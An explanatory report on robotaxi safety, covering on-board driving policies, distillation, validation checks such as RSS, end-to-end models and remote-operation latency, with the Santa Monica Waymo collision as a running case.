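# Safety of self-driving cars whose driving software runs in the car and is updated remotely by the developer

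## How the work is divided between the car and the developer

A driverless car does all of its own driving within set limits, and nobody aboard has to be ready to take over. Its driving software runs on a computer in the car. The developer, the company that makes the software, trains it on servers elsewhere, tests it and sends it to the car over a wireless network. Some weeks or months later, the developer sends a replacement. Most driverless cars on the road today are taxis, called "robotaxis". Staff in distant offices can advise a car that gets stuck, but they do not steer it around pedestrians.

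The usual terms come from SAE International, an engineering society whose standard J3016 sorts vehicle automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road the whole time and remains responsible for what happens. At Level 4, the car handles all the driving, including responding to its own failures and stopping safely after them, but only in certain places or conditions. A Level 2 driver can brake when the car makes a mistake, but a Level 4 robotaxi can't rely on a person to do so, because it may be empty or have only a passenger in the back seat.

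At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) drives the car. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (International Transport Forum, 2025) gives SAE's definition of an ADS as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions for which the developer has designed it. The area where it is permitted to drive can shrink quickly. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its rides on city streets continued.

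### A child steps into the road

At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left and drove north at 17 mph. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

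The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, divides driving into three layers. Choosing a destination is strategic; detecting objects, locating the car and planning its next movement are tactical; and steering and braking are operational. The automated driving system (ADS) in the car performs the tactical and operational work continuously. Its driving policy, which is largely learned from data, turns sensor readings into a planned path. This policy is often a small model that the developer has trained to imitate a larger one (distillation). In some designs, a separate on-board check, the validation layer, can reject the path the policy proposes.

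Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the company's system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Hard braking on dry asphalt reduces speed by about 8 meters per second every second, so the drop from 17 to 6 mph (4.9 meters per second) takes roughly 0.6 seconds and a little over three meters of road. If a person watching a video feed had needed one second to notice the girl and react, the car would have traveled 7.6 meters in that time, farther than it traveled during the braking itself.

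A Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. SAE calls this kind of help remote assistance, meaning that a distant person supplies information or advice while the ADS keeps driving.

The developer's part in the event was over before the girl opened the car door. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), a copy of the crash report that Waymo filed with the federal government, lists the software as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10", the driver as "None" and the trip as within the ODD. Waymo's internal version numbers may be more detailed than this public label. A release is a numbered version of the driving software that stays fixed until the next one replaces it. Whatever Waymo had taught the policy about schools, parked cars and children was in the release that the car was running that morning, and Waymo could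 not add anything else in time.

Waymo argues that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The figure comes from Waymo's own model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed, and if it is right, the ADS braked much better than a person would have. But the comparison assumes that the human driver was also going 17 mph, and a careful driver might already have been going slower. The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but the car was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Five days later, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, with children about (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

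The on-board computer determines how fast the car reacts. It also decides on the spot how cautiously to approach a school, but it uses a policy whose driving behavior the developer set long before. If NHTSA concludes that this behavior is wrong, a remote agent can't correct it. Waymo would have to change the software in every car that has it, an estimated 3,067 cars according to NHTSA.

### Three time scales

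| Who or what acts | Typical time | What can change | In Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board computer | Fractions of a second | The car's path and speed | Hard braking from 17 to under 6 mph |
| Remote person | Seconds to minutes | What a stopped or hesitating car does next | A 911 call, then directions to the curb |
| Developer | Days to months | The driving policy in every car | Nothing that morning; any change waits for a later release |

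These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The NTSB's preliminary account contains no timings for the braking or the agent's response, so the first row is estimated from the arithmetic above and the second from what the agent has to do, which is look at the scene, understand it and answer.

Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, published notes on the software updates it sent to its driverless cars. Cruise's *January 2023 Software Release* (2023) included version 8 of a planning model called TSEL, which the company credited with roughly 20% smoother driving. Its *February 2023 Software Release* (2023) included versions 9 and 10.6 of the same model. So the part of the system that plans the car's movements could change more than once in a few weeks.

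A developer can update the cars' software quickly and still be slow to fix a fault. NHTSA began looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in October 2025, and Waymo said that it had finished installing a software remedy by November. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry a year later into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026. Even on the company's account, the developer took several months to fix the fault, and during those months the cars kept driving past schools with whatever driving software they had at the time.

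### The policy stays frozen between releases

Unlike a new driver, a self-driving car normally does not learn from experience as it drives. Its learned policy is a very large calculation whose results depend on numerical settings called parameters. The developer adjusts these parameters on its own computers during training, then fixes them, tests the result and sends it to the cars. Driving does not change the parameters, so under this arrangement the Santa Monica car had exactly the same policy after the collision as before it. The developer can use recordings of such an event to help retrain the policy, and any resulting change reaches the whole fleet in a later release.

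The public evidence is indirect, but it all suggests that developers finish updating a driving model before installing it in cars. Cruise's notes describe numbered models that are finished when they reach the cars, each replacing the last. *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5 Automated Vehicles* (2021), a conference paper on what to do when a learned model contributes to a crash, describes engineers updating the model before deploying it to the vehicle. Neither source describes a car that rewrites its own policy on the road.

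The International Transport Forum, however, describes nearly the opposite. It says the AI code in an automated vehicle is "neither stable nor fixed" and may reconfigure itself as it gathers data in use, so the vehicle could become, in effect, a different one from the one that was certified. This is a fair warning about what machine learning makes possible, but it seems doubtful as a description of present robotaxis. The passage gives no example of a vehicle that works this way, and a developer has a strong reason to avoid it. If several thousand cars each adjusted their own driving policy, each would soon be running a different policy that no one had tested.

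There are small exceptions in which the software learns in the car. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, describe a program that learns, while the car is in use, how long that car takes to respond to a steering command. The delay differs between models and even between two cars of the same model, so it makes sense to measure it in each car. The result affects how the car steers, but the program calibrates only this one quantity and does not teach the car new behavior, such as how to drive near a school. A human driver also supervises the software.

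Freezing the parameters gives testers a fixed policy to test, but it does not guarantee identical behavior or make the policy easy to predict. The policy responds to sensor data, and two scenes that look alike to a person may differ in ways that lead to different paths. The International Transport Forum adds that machine-learning systems may act differently even when the sensor inputs are the same.

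### The fleets in December 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. By mid-November it offered rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. The company says its robotaxis have covered 10 million autonomous miles, against more than 200 million for Waymo, but did not make clear whether supervised miles count (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). In late November, 1,107 of Tesla's two-seat Cybercabs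 were registered in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Waymo's nearest Chinese counterpart is Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu. It completed 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or close to 250,000 a week (Baidu, 2026). By October it was present in 30 cities, according to a report on Baidu's third-quarter results (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026), but that count includes places such as London where it was still only testing.

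### What could justify trust

Governments have long regulated road safety by checking the driver and the vehicle separately. New drivers get a license after showing that they are fit to drive, know the rules and can handle a car in a practical test. The test does not prove that they will always drive well, but it works tolerably because the person who passed it is the one who goes on driving and answers for the consequences. The vehicle has to meet its own standards, such as those for brakes and tires. An automated driving system (ADS) fits neither check, because it is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job, and the developer may replace it a few weeks after it passes a test.

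The International Transport Forum asks what a regulator should certify, and when, if the driving software can change. If the software stays fixed between releases, the problem is more manageable than the Forum fears, because the regulator can examine a fixed version. But each examination covers only one release. The next may handle construction zones better and, unintentionally, school buses worse.

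Each release puts the same driving policy into every car that receives it, so a flaw can endanger the people around all of those cars, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people around one. The Forum, drawing on work by the safety researchers Koopman and Widen, warns that an update could therefore set off a cluster of crashes with a common cause, which statistics that treat failures as independent would be unlikely to predict. Releases can also deliver a good correction to every car, while driving schools have no way to correct all human drivers at once.

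Much of the evidence for trusting a driving policy has to come from before its release, because nobody can correct the policy in the moment and a moving car may have six tenths of a second to respond correctly. Evidence from the road is more convincing, but it takes time to collect, and the developer regularly replaces the policy, so the cars may be running a different one by then.

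## The policy that runs in the car and the checks on it

Many times a second, the on-board computer combines the latest sensor readings, predicts how nearby people and vehicles will move, proposes paths, checks them, and turns one into steering and braking. The computer's speed and power limit how large the driving policy can be. People in the industry disagree about how much a separate validation layer adds.

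### From sensors to steering

Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane ahead of a Waymo car and a cyclist is coming the other way. The car's lidar, which times reflected pulses of laser light, measures the van's distance and shape. Its cameras detect the van's flashing hazard lights. Its radar measures the cyclist's speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog that would block a camera's view. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), the system treats its detailed map as one more input, so the computer can focus its processing on whatever is new or moving.

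A neural network that Waymo calls the sensor fusion encoder combines the sensor readings over time. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the encoder outputs a list of objects that an engineer can read, such as a stationary van or a moving cyclist. It also outputs embeddings, long strings of numbers that can preserve details the list leaves out, such as the angle of the cyclist's head.

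Another network, the world decoder, uses both to predict what everyone else will do and to generate paths for the car. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the predictions and the car's own actions as outputs of the same decoder. Handling them together makes sense because the cyclist may slow down if the car pulls out.

A path includes timing as well as position. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a research model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, each path consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, which cover about six seconds of driving. The model outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each step, and these determine the points.

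The car may have several candidate paths, such as stopping behind the van or pulling out once the cyclist has passed. The planning software described in NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* scores a set of them and picks the best. In Waymo's design, the validation layer checks every path. If a path is rejected, a system of this kind might try another or brake. Control software then converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake force, and corrects for conditions such as a wet road.

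The car follows only the beginning of each path, because a newer one soon replaces it. This frequent replanning corrects many small mistakes, but it helps less when a child steps out a few meters ahead, as happened in Santa Monica.

### How much time and power the computer has

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) gives the time for a decision only as "milliseconds". NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds from sensor input to planned path in road tests. A car going 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car in Santa Monica, travels about 75 centimeters in that time.

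The same family of models can be far slower. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, ran NVIDIA's public version on a DGX Spark, a compact AI computer. It took about four seconds to produce one path, in which time a car at 17 mph travels 30 meters. Jeon and colleagues used a different computer from NVIDIA's and gave the model 16 images from four cameras, whereas NVIDIA's research concentrated on two front-facing cameras. Their result therefore doesn't refute NVIDIA's figure, but it shows how much speed depends on the hardware and setup.

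Generating text took one to two of the four seconds. Alpamayo generates a short written explanation before it produces a path, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its explanations were 11 to 20 tokens long, and it generated about 10 tokens a second on the DGX Spark.

The car limits how big a computer the developer can install. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo's computer has to fit in the trunk, run off the car's battery, and survive vibration and heat. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), notes from a talk by the company, says the chip that processes the sensor data must use under 75 watts and that the cooling liquid can be at 60°C.

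Chipmakers usually state computing power in TOPS, or trillions of simple operations per second. NVIDIA gives 254 TOPS for Orin, one of its car computers, and 1,000 for the newer Thor. Waymo's figures differ by source. The notes from the talk give 160 for its chip, while the company's own post gives over 1,000 for its custom chips. The larger number may cover several chips or be counted differently, but neither source explains the gap. Waymo argued in the talk that such totals matter less than the speed a chip achieves on the real task, which seems right. A car has only one scene to process and needs the answer at once, so it can't keep its processors busy by handling many requests together, as a data center can.

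The computer also has to answer on time every time. If it takes 50 milliseconds on average but occasionally takes a full second, the car could hit someone during that second. Waymo's chip therefore runs its networks as fixed sequences of instructions with no branches, which makes their running time predictable. The car's computer has two halves that normally share the work, and if one fails, the other takes over. Presumably a single half has to be powerful enough to bring the car safely to a stop.

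### Fitting a large model into the car

Larger models do drive better, at least up to a point. When NVIDIA compared versions of Alpamayo-R1 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the larger one's planned paths were 11% closer to the paths that human drivers had taken. (The measure takes the best of six attempts, so it flatters both.)

But large models are hard to run in a car. The parameters of Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, take up 22 gigabytes, and NVIDIA recommends data-center processors for it. The memory in Waymo's chip can deliver 273 gigabytes a second, according to ServeTheHome. At that rate, reading the parameters once would take 80 milliseconds, and a model that generates text has to read most of its parameters again for every token.

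Developers get around this by distillation. They run a large "teacher" model on many driving scenes and train a small "student" to reproduce its outputs. Only the student goes into the car. Waymo says its teachers are too big to make real-time decisions on board, so it uses this method and gives the student the same overall structure as the teacher. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 1.5 as a ready-made teacher for other companies.

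The student could instead learn directly from recordings of good driving, but a recording contains only the path the driver took. A teacher can also supply its internal description of the scene and label as many new scenes as the developer wants. In *RT-VLA*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with and without distillation from a larger model, SimLingo, then tested it on 220 simulated routes. Models gained points for finishing the route and lost points for violations. The small model scored 34 without distillation and 85 with it, about the same as its teacher.

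The results from Huang and colleagues also show where the time goes:

| Model | Time per image | Distance at 17 mph | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with language | 1,544 ms | 11.7 m | 85.07 |
| Large, without language | 41 ms | 0.3 m | 85.94 |
| Small, with language | 196 ms | 1.5 m | 85.19 |
| Small, without language | 34 ms | 0.3 m | 85.19 |

The paper's headline result is a 45-fold increase in speed, from 1,544 to 34 milliseconds. Most of that comes from leaving out language, since the large model without language took only 41 milliseconds and had the highest score of all. Distillation made a bigger difference when language was kept. All these times were measured on an A100, a data-center processor, so they would probably be longer in a car.

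Using language is slow and adds nothing to the average score, but Waymo says some situations require general knowledge. Its system therefore includes a vision-language model, a network that works with both images and text, which the company trained using Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the sensible thing is to turn around or take another route. Interpreting a police officer's hand signals at a crash also requires general knowledge.

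Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning to drive on their own. It therefore runs one in parallel with a sensor fusion encoder. The encoder handles immediate reactions, while the slower vision-language model sends hints to the world decoder.

With this arrangement, the car can react to a solid object sooner than to a hazard it has to interpret. Waymo doesn't say in its posts how long a hint takes to arrive. If it took one second, a car going 34 mph would travel 15 meters before the hint arrived. That delay may not matter for a fire visible from a block away, but the car has less time to respond to an officer who steps out and raises a hand.

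### What the smaller model may lose

A student model can score well on average and still lose some of its teacher's abilities. If one test scene in 10,000 contains a burning vehicle, failing every such scene lowers the student's average score by only 0.01 percentage points. Wang (2026) argues more generally in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that similar scores on the main test do not imply similar abilities elsewhere, and that the ability to handle rare cases is among those most likely to be lost.

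The training method gives a reason to expect this. In its simplest form, distillation looks for the student $S$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,d(T(x), S(x))\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a scene from the training collection $D$, $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the outputs of teacher and student, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. The formula is an average. If $D$ contains very few closed lanes, the student can get them badly wrong and still come close to the minimum, and a small model has less room for behavior that barely affects the average.

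Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) measured such losses directly in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*. They trained a policy to drive a small simulated robot car through five tasks: following a lane on a short loop, following a lane on a longer loop, avoiding pedestrians, stopping at a stop sign and then continuing, and handling pedestrians and a stop sign together. When they cut the policy from 73,986 parameters to 6,210, it failed all five tasks.

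Next they used distillation to repair it, with the original policy as the teacher. When they took training scenes only from the last and most complicated task, the student completed both stop-sign tasks but did not finish any run of the other three, including plain lane following. When they drew scenes from all five tasks and changed nothing else, the student passed all five.

The last step was to store the student's parameters as 8-bit integers, a common way to make a network faster. The converted student stopped correctly at the stop sign, but in five of eight runs it never started again. With a different conversion method, the car drove through the stop line in four of eight runs, and in seven of eight when there were also pedestrians. Yet on the usual test, which compares a student's outputs with its teacher's, the version that ran stop signs scored better than the one that got stuck.

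This is a toy system with a network perhaps a hundred thousand times smaller than those in the Alpamayo comparison, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a robotaxi's policy loses an ability. The 8-bit conversion also did not harm the original, uncut policy, so a larger network may tolerate it well. But the experiment does show that a student can lose a whole behavior with little sign of it in the usual comparison, and that the choice of training scenes can determine which behaviors it keeps. Waymo seems aware of the precision problem. It said in its chip talk that it favors more precise numbers to preserve quality, although its chip performs only half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

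A better teacher does not fully solve the problem either. *Drive-KD* (2026) tried teachers of several sizes on small driving models and found that a larger teacher could improve one of the student's abilities and worsen another. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), which is not about driving, found that students pick up a disproportionate share of their teachers' mistakes. If Waymo's teacher misjudges a certain kind of closed lane, its student may well do the same.

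Waymo says that distillation lets it keep the large models' superior performance. Its account has no figures comparing the teacher and student models in rare situations, where such figures would be most useful.

### A check that engineers can write down

If the policy may have lost something, a second piece of software can look for dangerous paths before the car follows them. The simplest kind applies a formula. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of such formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The best known gives the minimum distance that a car should keep from the vehicle in front:

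$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the rear car's speed and $v_f$ is the front car's speed. The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_{\min}$, a rate it can always achieve. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

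For example, two cars are traveling one behind the other at 15 meters per second, about 34 mph. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 meters before it brakes. By then it is going 16 meters per second, so it needs another 16² / 8 = 32 meters to stop. The front car stops in 15² / 16, or about 14.1 meters. The minimum distance is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 meters. The check rejects any proposed path that would bring the rear car closer than that.

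The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, the minimum distance doubles to about 51 meters. If engineers assume that the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to under 10 meters. A car that leaves very long gaps will annoy other drivers, who will keep cutting in, so a developer has reasons to choose less cautious numbers. Because the numbers are explicit, a regulator can ask why a company chose 4 m/s² and test whether its cars can brake that hard in the rain. NVIDIA says it contributed to IEEE 2846, an industry standard on the assumptions that go into such models.

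The formula works only if its inputs are right. Suppose the car ahead is 20 meters away, but the perception software puts it at 30. The check compares 30 with the required 25.7 and approves a gap that is nearly six meters too short. If the software misses the car ahead, the check has no distance to compare.

It also covers only one kind of danger. A lane beside a burning vehicle, or one that workers have closed with a few cones, may be empty for hundreds of meters. A path down that lane can satisfy every rule about distance and still be wrong. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones. Engineers can add a rule against entering closed lanes, but the car still has to recognize that a lane is closed, and cones, signs and workers' gestures come in many combinations. A child hidden behind a parked SUV is a similar problem. RSS has a separate rule for places with limited visibility,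 but somebody has to decide where a hidden child might be and how fast she might run.

### When the check is itself learned

In an August 2026 post, Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, "AI-based" and a hard backstop. The layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

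A good reason to use a learned check is that it might recognize a closed lane that no distance formula would catch. But an engineer can work out by hand exactly when a formula rejects a path, and nobody can do that for a large neural network. In its description, Waymo doesn't say how much of the layer consists of fixed rules and how much is learned. Learned components may interpret the scene while fixed limits determine the final decision, which would be easier to trust than a network that does both.

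An "independent" check could be separate software, run on separate hardware, have learned from different data, or work from its own reading of the sensors. Its value for safety depends on whether it tends to fail at the same moments as the policy. A few shared errors can undo most of the benefit of a very good check. In a hypothetical example, a policy proposes 100 dangerous paths and the check catches 99% of them, so one gets through. If 30 of the 100 instead come from a perception error that the check shares, it misses all 30 and perhaps one of the others, so about 31 get through.

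Waymo says that the world decoder generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation", and that the readable list of objects makes it possible to check paths while the car is driving. So the validation layer seems to rely, at least in part, on the perception of the model it checks. If the sensor fusion encoder fails to register a pedestrian, the path and the check on it may both fail to account for her. Waymo may well have ways to deal with this, such as a separate test on the raw lidar data, but it doesn't describe any in these posts.

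Many bad paths come from poor planning in a scene that the car has perceived correctly, and a separate check can still catch those even if it uses the same list of objects. The claim of independence is weakest for perception errors and for unusual scenes that neither model learned to interpret.

Torc, a Daimler Truck subsidiary that develops self-driving trucks, describes a more traditional check. Its learned software has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and deterministic rules limit what it can do. These rules always give the same result for the same inputs, so Torc can test them more thoroughly than a network. Like the RSS formula, they would still depend on perception and would have trouble with a lane that is empty but closed.

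### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Other developers doubt that driving software needs so much internal structure. A pure end-to-end system is a single neural network that takes in sensor data and produces steering commands or a path, with no list of objects in between. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software that it had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with one such network, trained on millions of video clips. Wayve, a British company, argued in a 2021 paper, *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, that a system that learns to drive from data should be easier to extend to new cities than one built around detailed maps and hand-written rules.

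NVIDIA gives a more technical reason for training all the parts together. When engineers divide the software into parts, they also decide what each part passes to the next, and they will leave out things that matter. For example, the description "pedestrian, two meters from the curb, standing still" omits that she is looking at her phone. If a developer trains everything together, the training process determines what information to keep. Hand-written rules also don't cover every situation. Torc itself says that earlier self-driving vehicles could get stuck because of one misplaced cone.

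Waymo and Torc accept much of this. Both companies train the parts of their systems together. Waymo has also moved from many specialized models to a few large ones, but it keeps a readable list of objects. Both object to a system with no readable intermediate steps and no separate check. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's on-board software, says that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates at. He adds that even the best AI models make things up, and that a car can't start again after a bad answer as a chatbot can.

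Torc's main objection concerns updates. In a single network, it is hard to find the source of a mistake, and a change that fixes one situation can cause a regression in another. With separate modules, engineers can see whether the car failed to detect a cone or detected it and drove on anyway. This is an advantage for a developer that replaces its software every few weeks, but it doesn't rule out regressions. If a new perception module describes cones slightly differently, a planning module that learned from the old descriptions may respond differently too.

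One response from supporters of end-to-end models is to have the model generate reasons for its decisions. Alpamayo-R1 produces a written reason along with each path, and NVIDIA suggests this text could help check the car's decisions as it drives. The reasoning seemed to help in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The model left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error are too wide to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

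The model's written reason did not always match the path it planned. NVIDIA scored each case as 1 if the two agreed and 0 otherwise, and the average was 0.62 after the initial training. When NVIDIA rewarded the model for better reasoning alone, the explanations improved but the agreement score fell to 0.53. Rewarding agreement as well raised the score to 0.85. In the remaining cases, about one in seven, the model gave a reason for one maneuver and planned another, or gave a reason that the scoring software couldn't interpret. Such explanations may help engineers investigate a fault, but they would be a poor substitute for checking the path itself.

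End-to-end driving models can also be combined with separate checks. NVIDIA favors end-to-end models but recommends adding guardrails and estimates of uncertainty, and Alpamayo-R1 describes such models as still brittle in rare, dangerous situations. A developer could apply a distance check like the RSS formula to the output of any network that produces a path. The check would need its own source of information about nearby objects, which might make it more independent than a check that uses the policy's list of objects. Different types of sensor would help keep the two separate. Tesla relies on cameras, so a separate check in its cars would have to use the same images as the policy, and glare or darkness could cause both to fail.

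The case for separate checks seems the stronger one for a car with nobody at the wheel, mainly because a policy can lose a rare behavior without its developer noticing. But Waymo has offered little evidence of how well its check works. Neither its post nor the Axios interview includes results from the end-to-end systems it tried, and as Axios points out, the company benefits if regulators adopt standards that favor its approach. Waymo could greatly strengthen its case by publishing how often the validation layer rejects a path, how many of the rejected paths would have caused a crash, and how many dangerous paths the layer let through.

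## Why nobody can supervise the car from a distance in real time

If the validation layer misses a dangerous path, a person watching the car's cameras from an office would probably be too slow to prevent a crash. Receiving the pictures, noticing the danger, deciding what to do and sending a command back to the brakes is likely to take more than a second over a mobile network.

### Where the time goes

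Suppose a remote driver is controlling a car when a pedestrian steps off the curb. The car's camera captures the scene, perhaps 30 times a second. A computer in the car compresses the video, because a single 1280-by-720-pixel camera produces about 660 megabits of raw footage a second, which is far too much to send. The compressed video goes over the mobile network to the office (the uplink), where another computer unpacks it and displays it on a monitor. The remote driver sees the pedestrian, decides to brake and presses a pedal. The command travels back over the network (the downlink), the car's software turns it into a brake signal, and the brakes begin to grip.

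Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed this loop for steering, excluding the person's reaction time, in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*. They attached motion sensors to the remote steering wheel and the one in the car. When the car's wheel moved, a light came on in front of the car's camera, and a sensor on the office monitor recorded when the light appeared there. Over commercial 4G and 5G networks in Luxembourg, the loop took about 500 milliseconds on average.

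The command path, from the remote wheel to the car's wheel, accounted for up to 60% of that delay, even though a steering command contains far less data than video. The path includes the car's own software and steering mechanism, which a faster network would not speed up. The car was parked and the remote station was in a nearby building, so the delay might well be longer with a moving car and a distant office.

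### How far the car travels in the meantime

The distance a car covers before a remote command has any effect is its speed multiplied by the total delay:

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{up}} + t_{\text{human}} + t_{\text{down}})$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_{\text{up}}$ is the time from the camera to the monitor, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the person needs to notice and react, and $t_{\text{down}}$ is the time from the pedal to the brakes. At 65 mph a car travels 29 meters per second. With 250 milliseconds each way and one second for the person, the delay is 1.5 seconds, and the car covers about 44 meters before it starts to slow. Hard braking at 8 meters per second squared then takes another 53 meters. At 25 mph the car covers 17 meters during the delay, about twice the 8 meters it needs to brake to a stop.

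Most of this delay is the person's reaction time, which a driver sitting in the car would need too:

| Who or what reacts | Delay | At 17 mph | At 25 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-board computer | 0.1 s | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 2.9 m |
| Computer in a distant data center | 0.5 s | 3.8 m | 5.6 m | 14.5 m |
| Driver in the car | 1 s | 7.6 m | 11.2 m | 29 m |
| Remote driver | 1.5 s | 11.4 m | 16.8 m | 43.5 m |

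The first row uses roughly the planning time NVIDIA measured for Alpamayo-R1. The second row is for a hypothetical distant computer that decides instantly. One second is reasonable for a person who is paying attention, but someone who isn't expecting trouble may take longer.

The table also shows why replacing the remote person with a large AI model in a data center wouldn't solve the problem. It would remove the second that the person adds but leave the half second added by the network and machinery. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) examines camera-based lane keeping over a delayed network and finds that performance does not fall at a constant rate as the delay grows. An extra 100 milliseconds may therefore matter much more on a slow connection than on a fast one, or much less.

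### The delays that companies report

In February 2026 the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven developers for their average and worst-case latency (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It asked how long a person takes to begin responding to a car's request, and how long the car then takes to act on the answer. The published figures mostly cover only the time a message spends in transmission. The table gives those in the office's later report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A dash means the report has no figure.

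| Company | Typical latency, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, argued that the number doesn't matter. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter to the senator, although its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is nearly stationary, and the company limits them to 10 mph. At that speed a car travels 6.7 meters in 1.5 seconds, so the limit makes the delay much less dangerous.

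Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the company's latency to the blink of an eye. In its letter, Waymo puts a blink at 100 to 400 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 3 to 12 meters. Waymo also says that physical distance matters much less than a message's route through the network, and points out that its US centers are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the Philippine latency is two-thirds higher than the US figure. Both points are reasonable. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so an extra 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds, which would be lost in rounding. The roughly 11,000 kilometers between California and the Philippines add at least 55 milliseconds, over half of the 100-millisecond gap between the US and Philippine figures.

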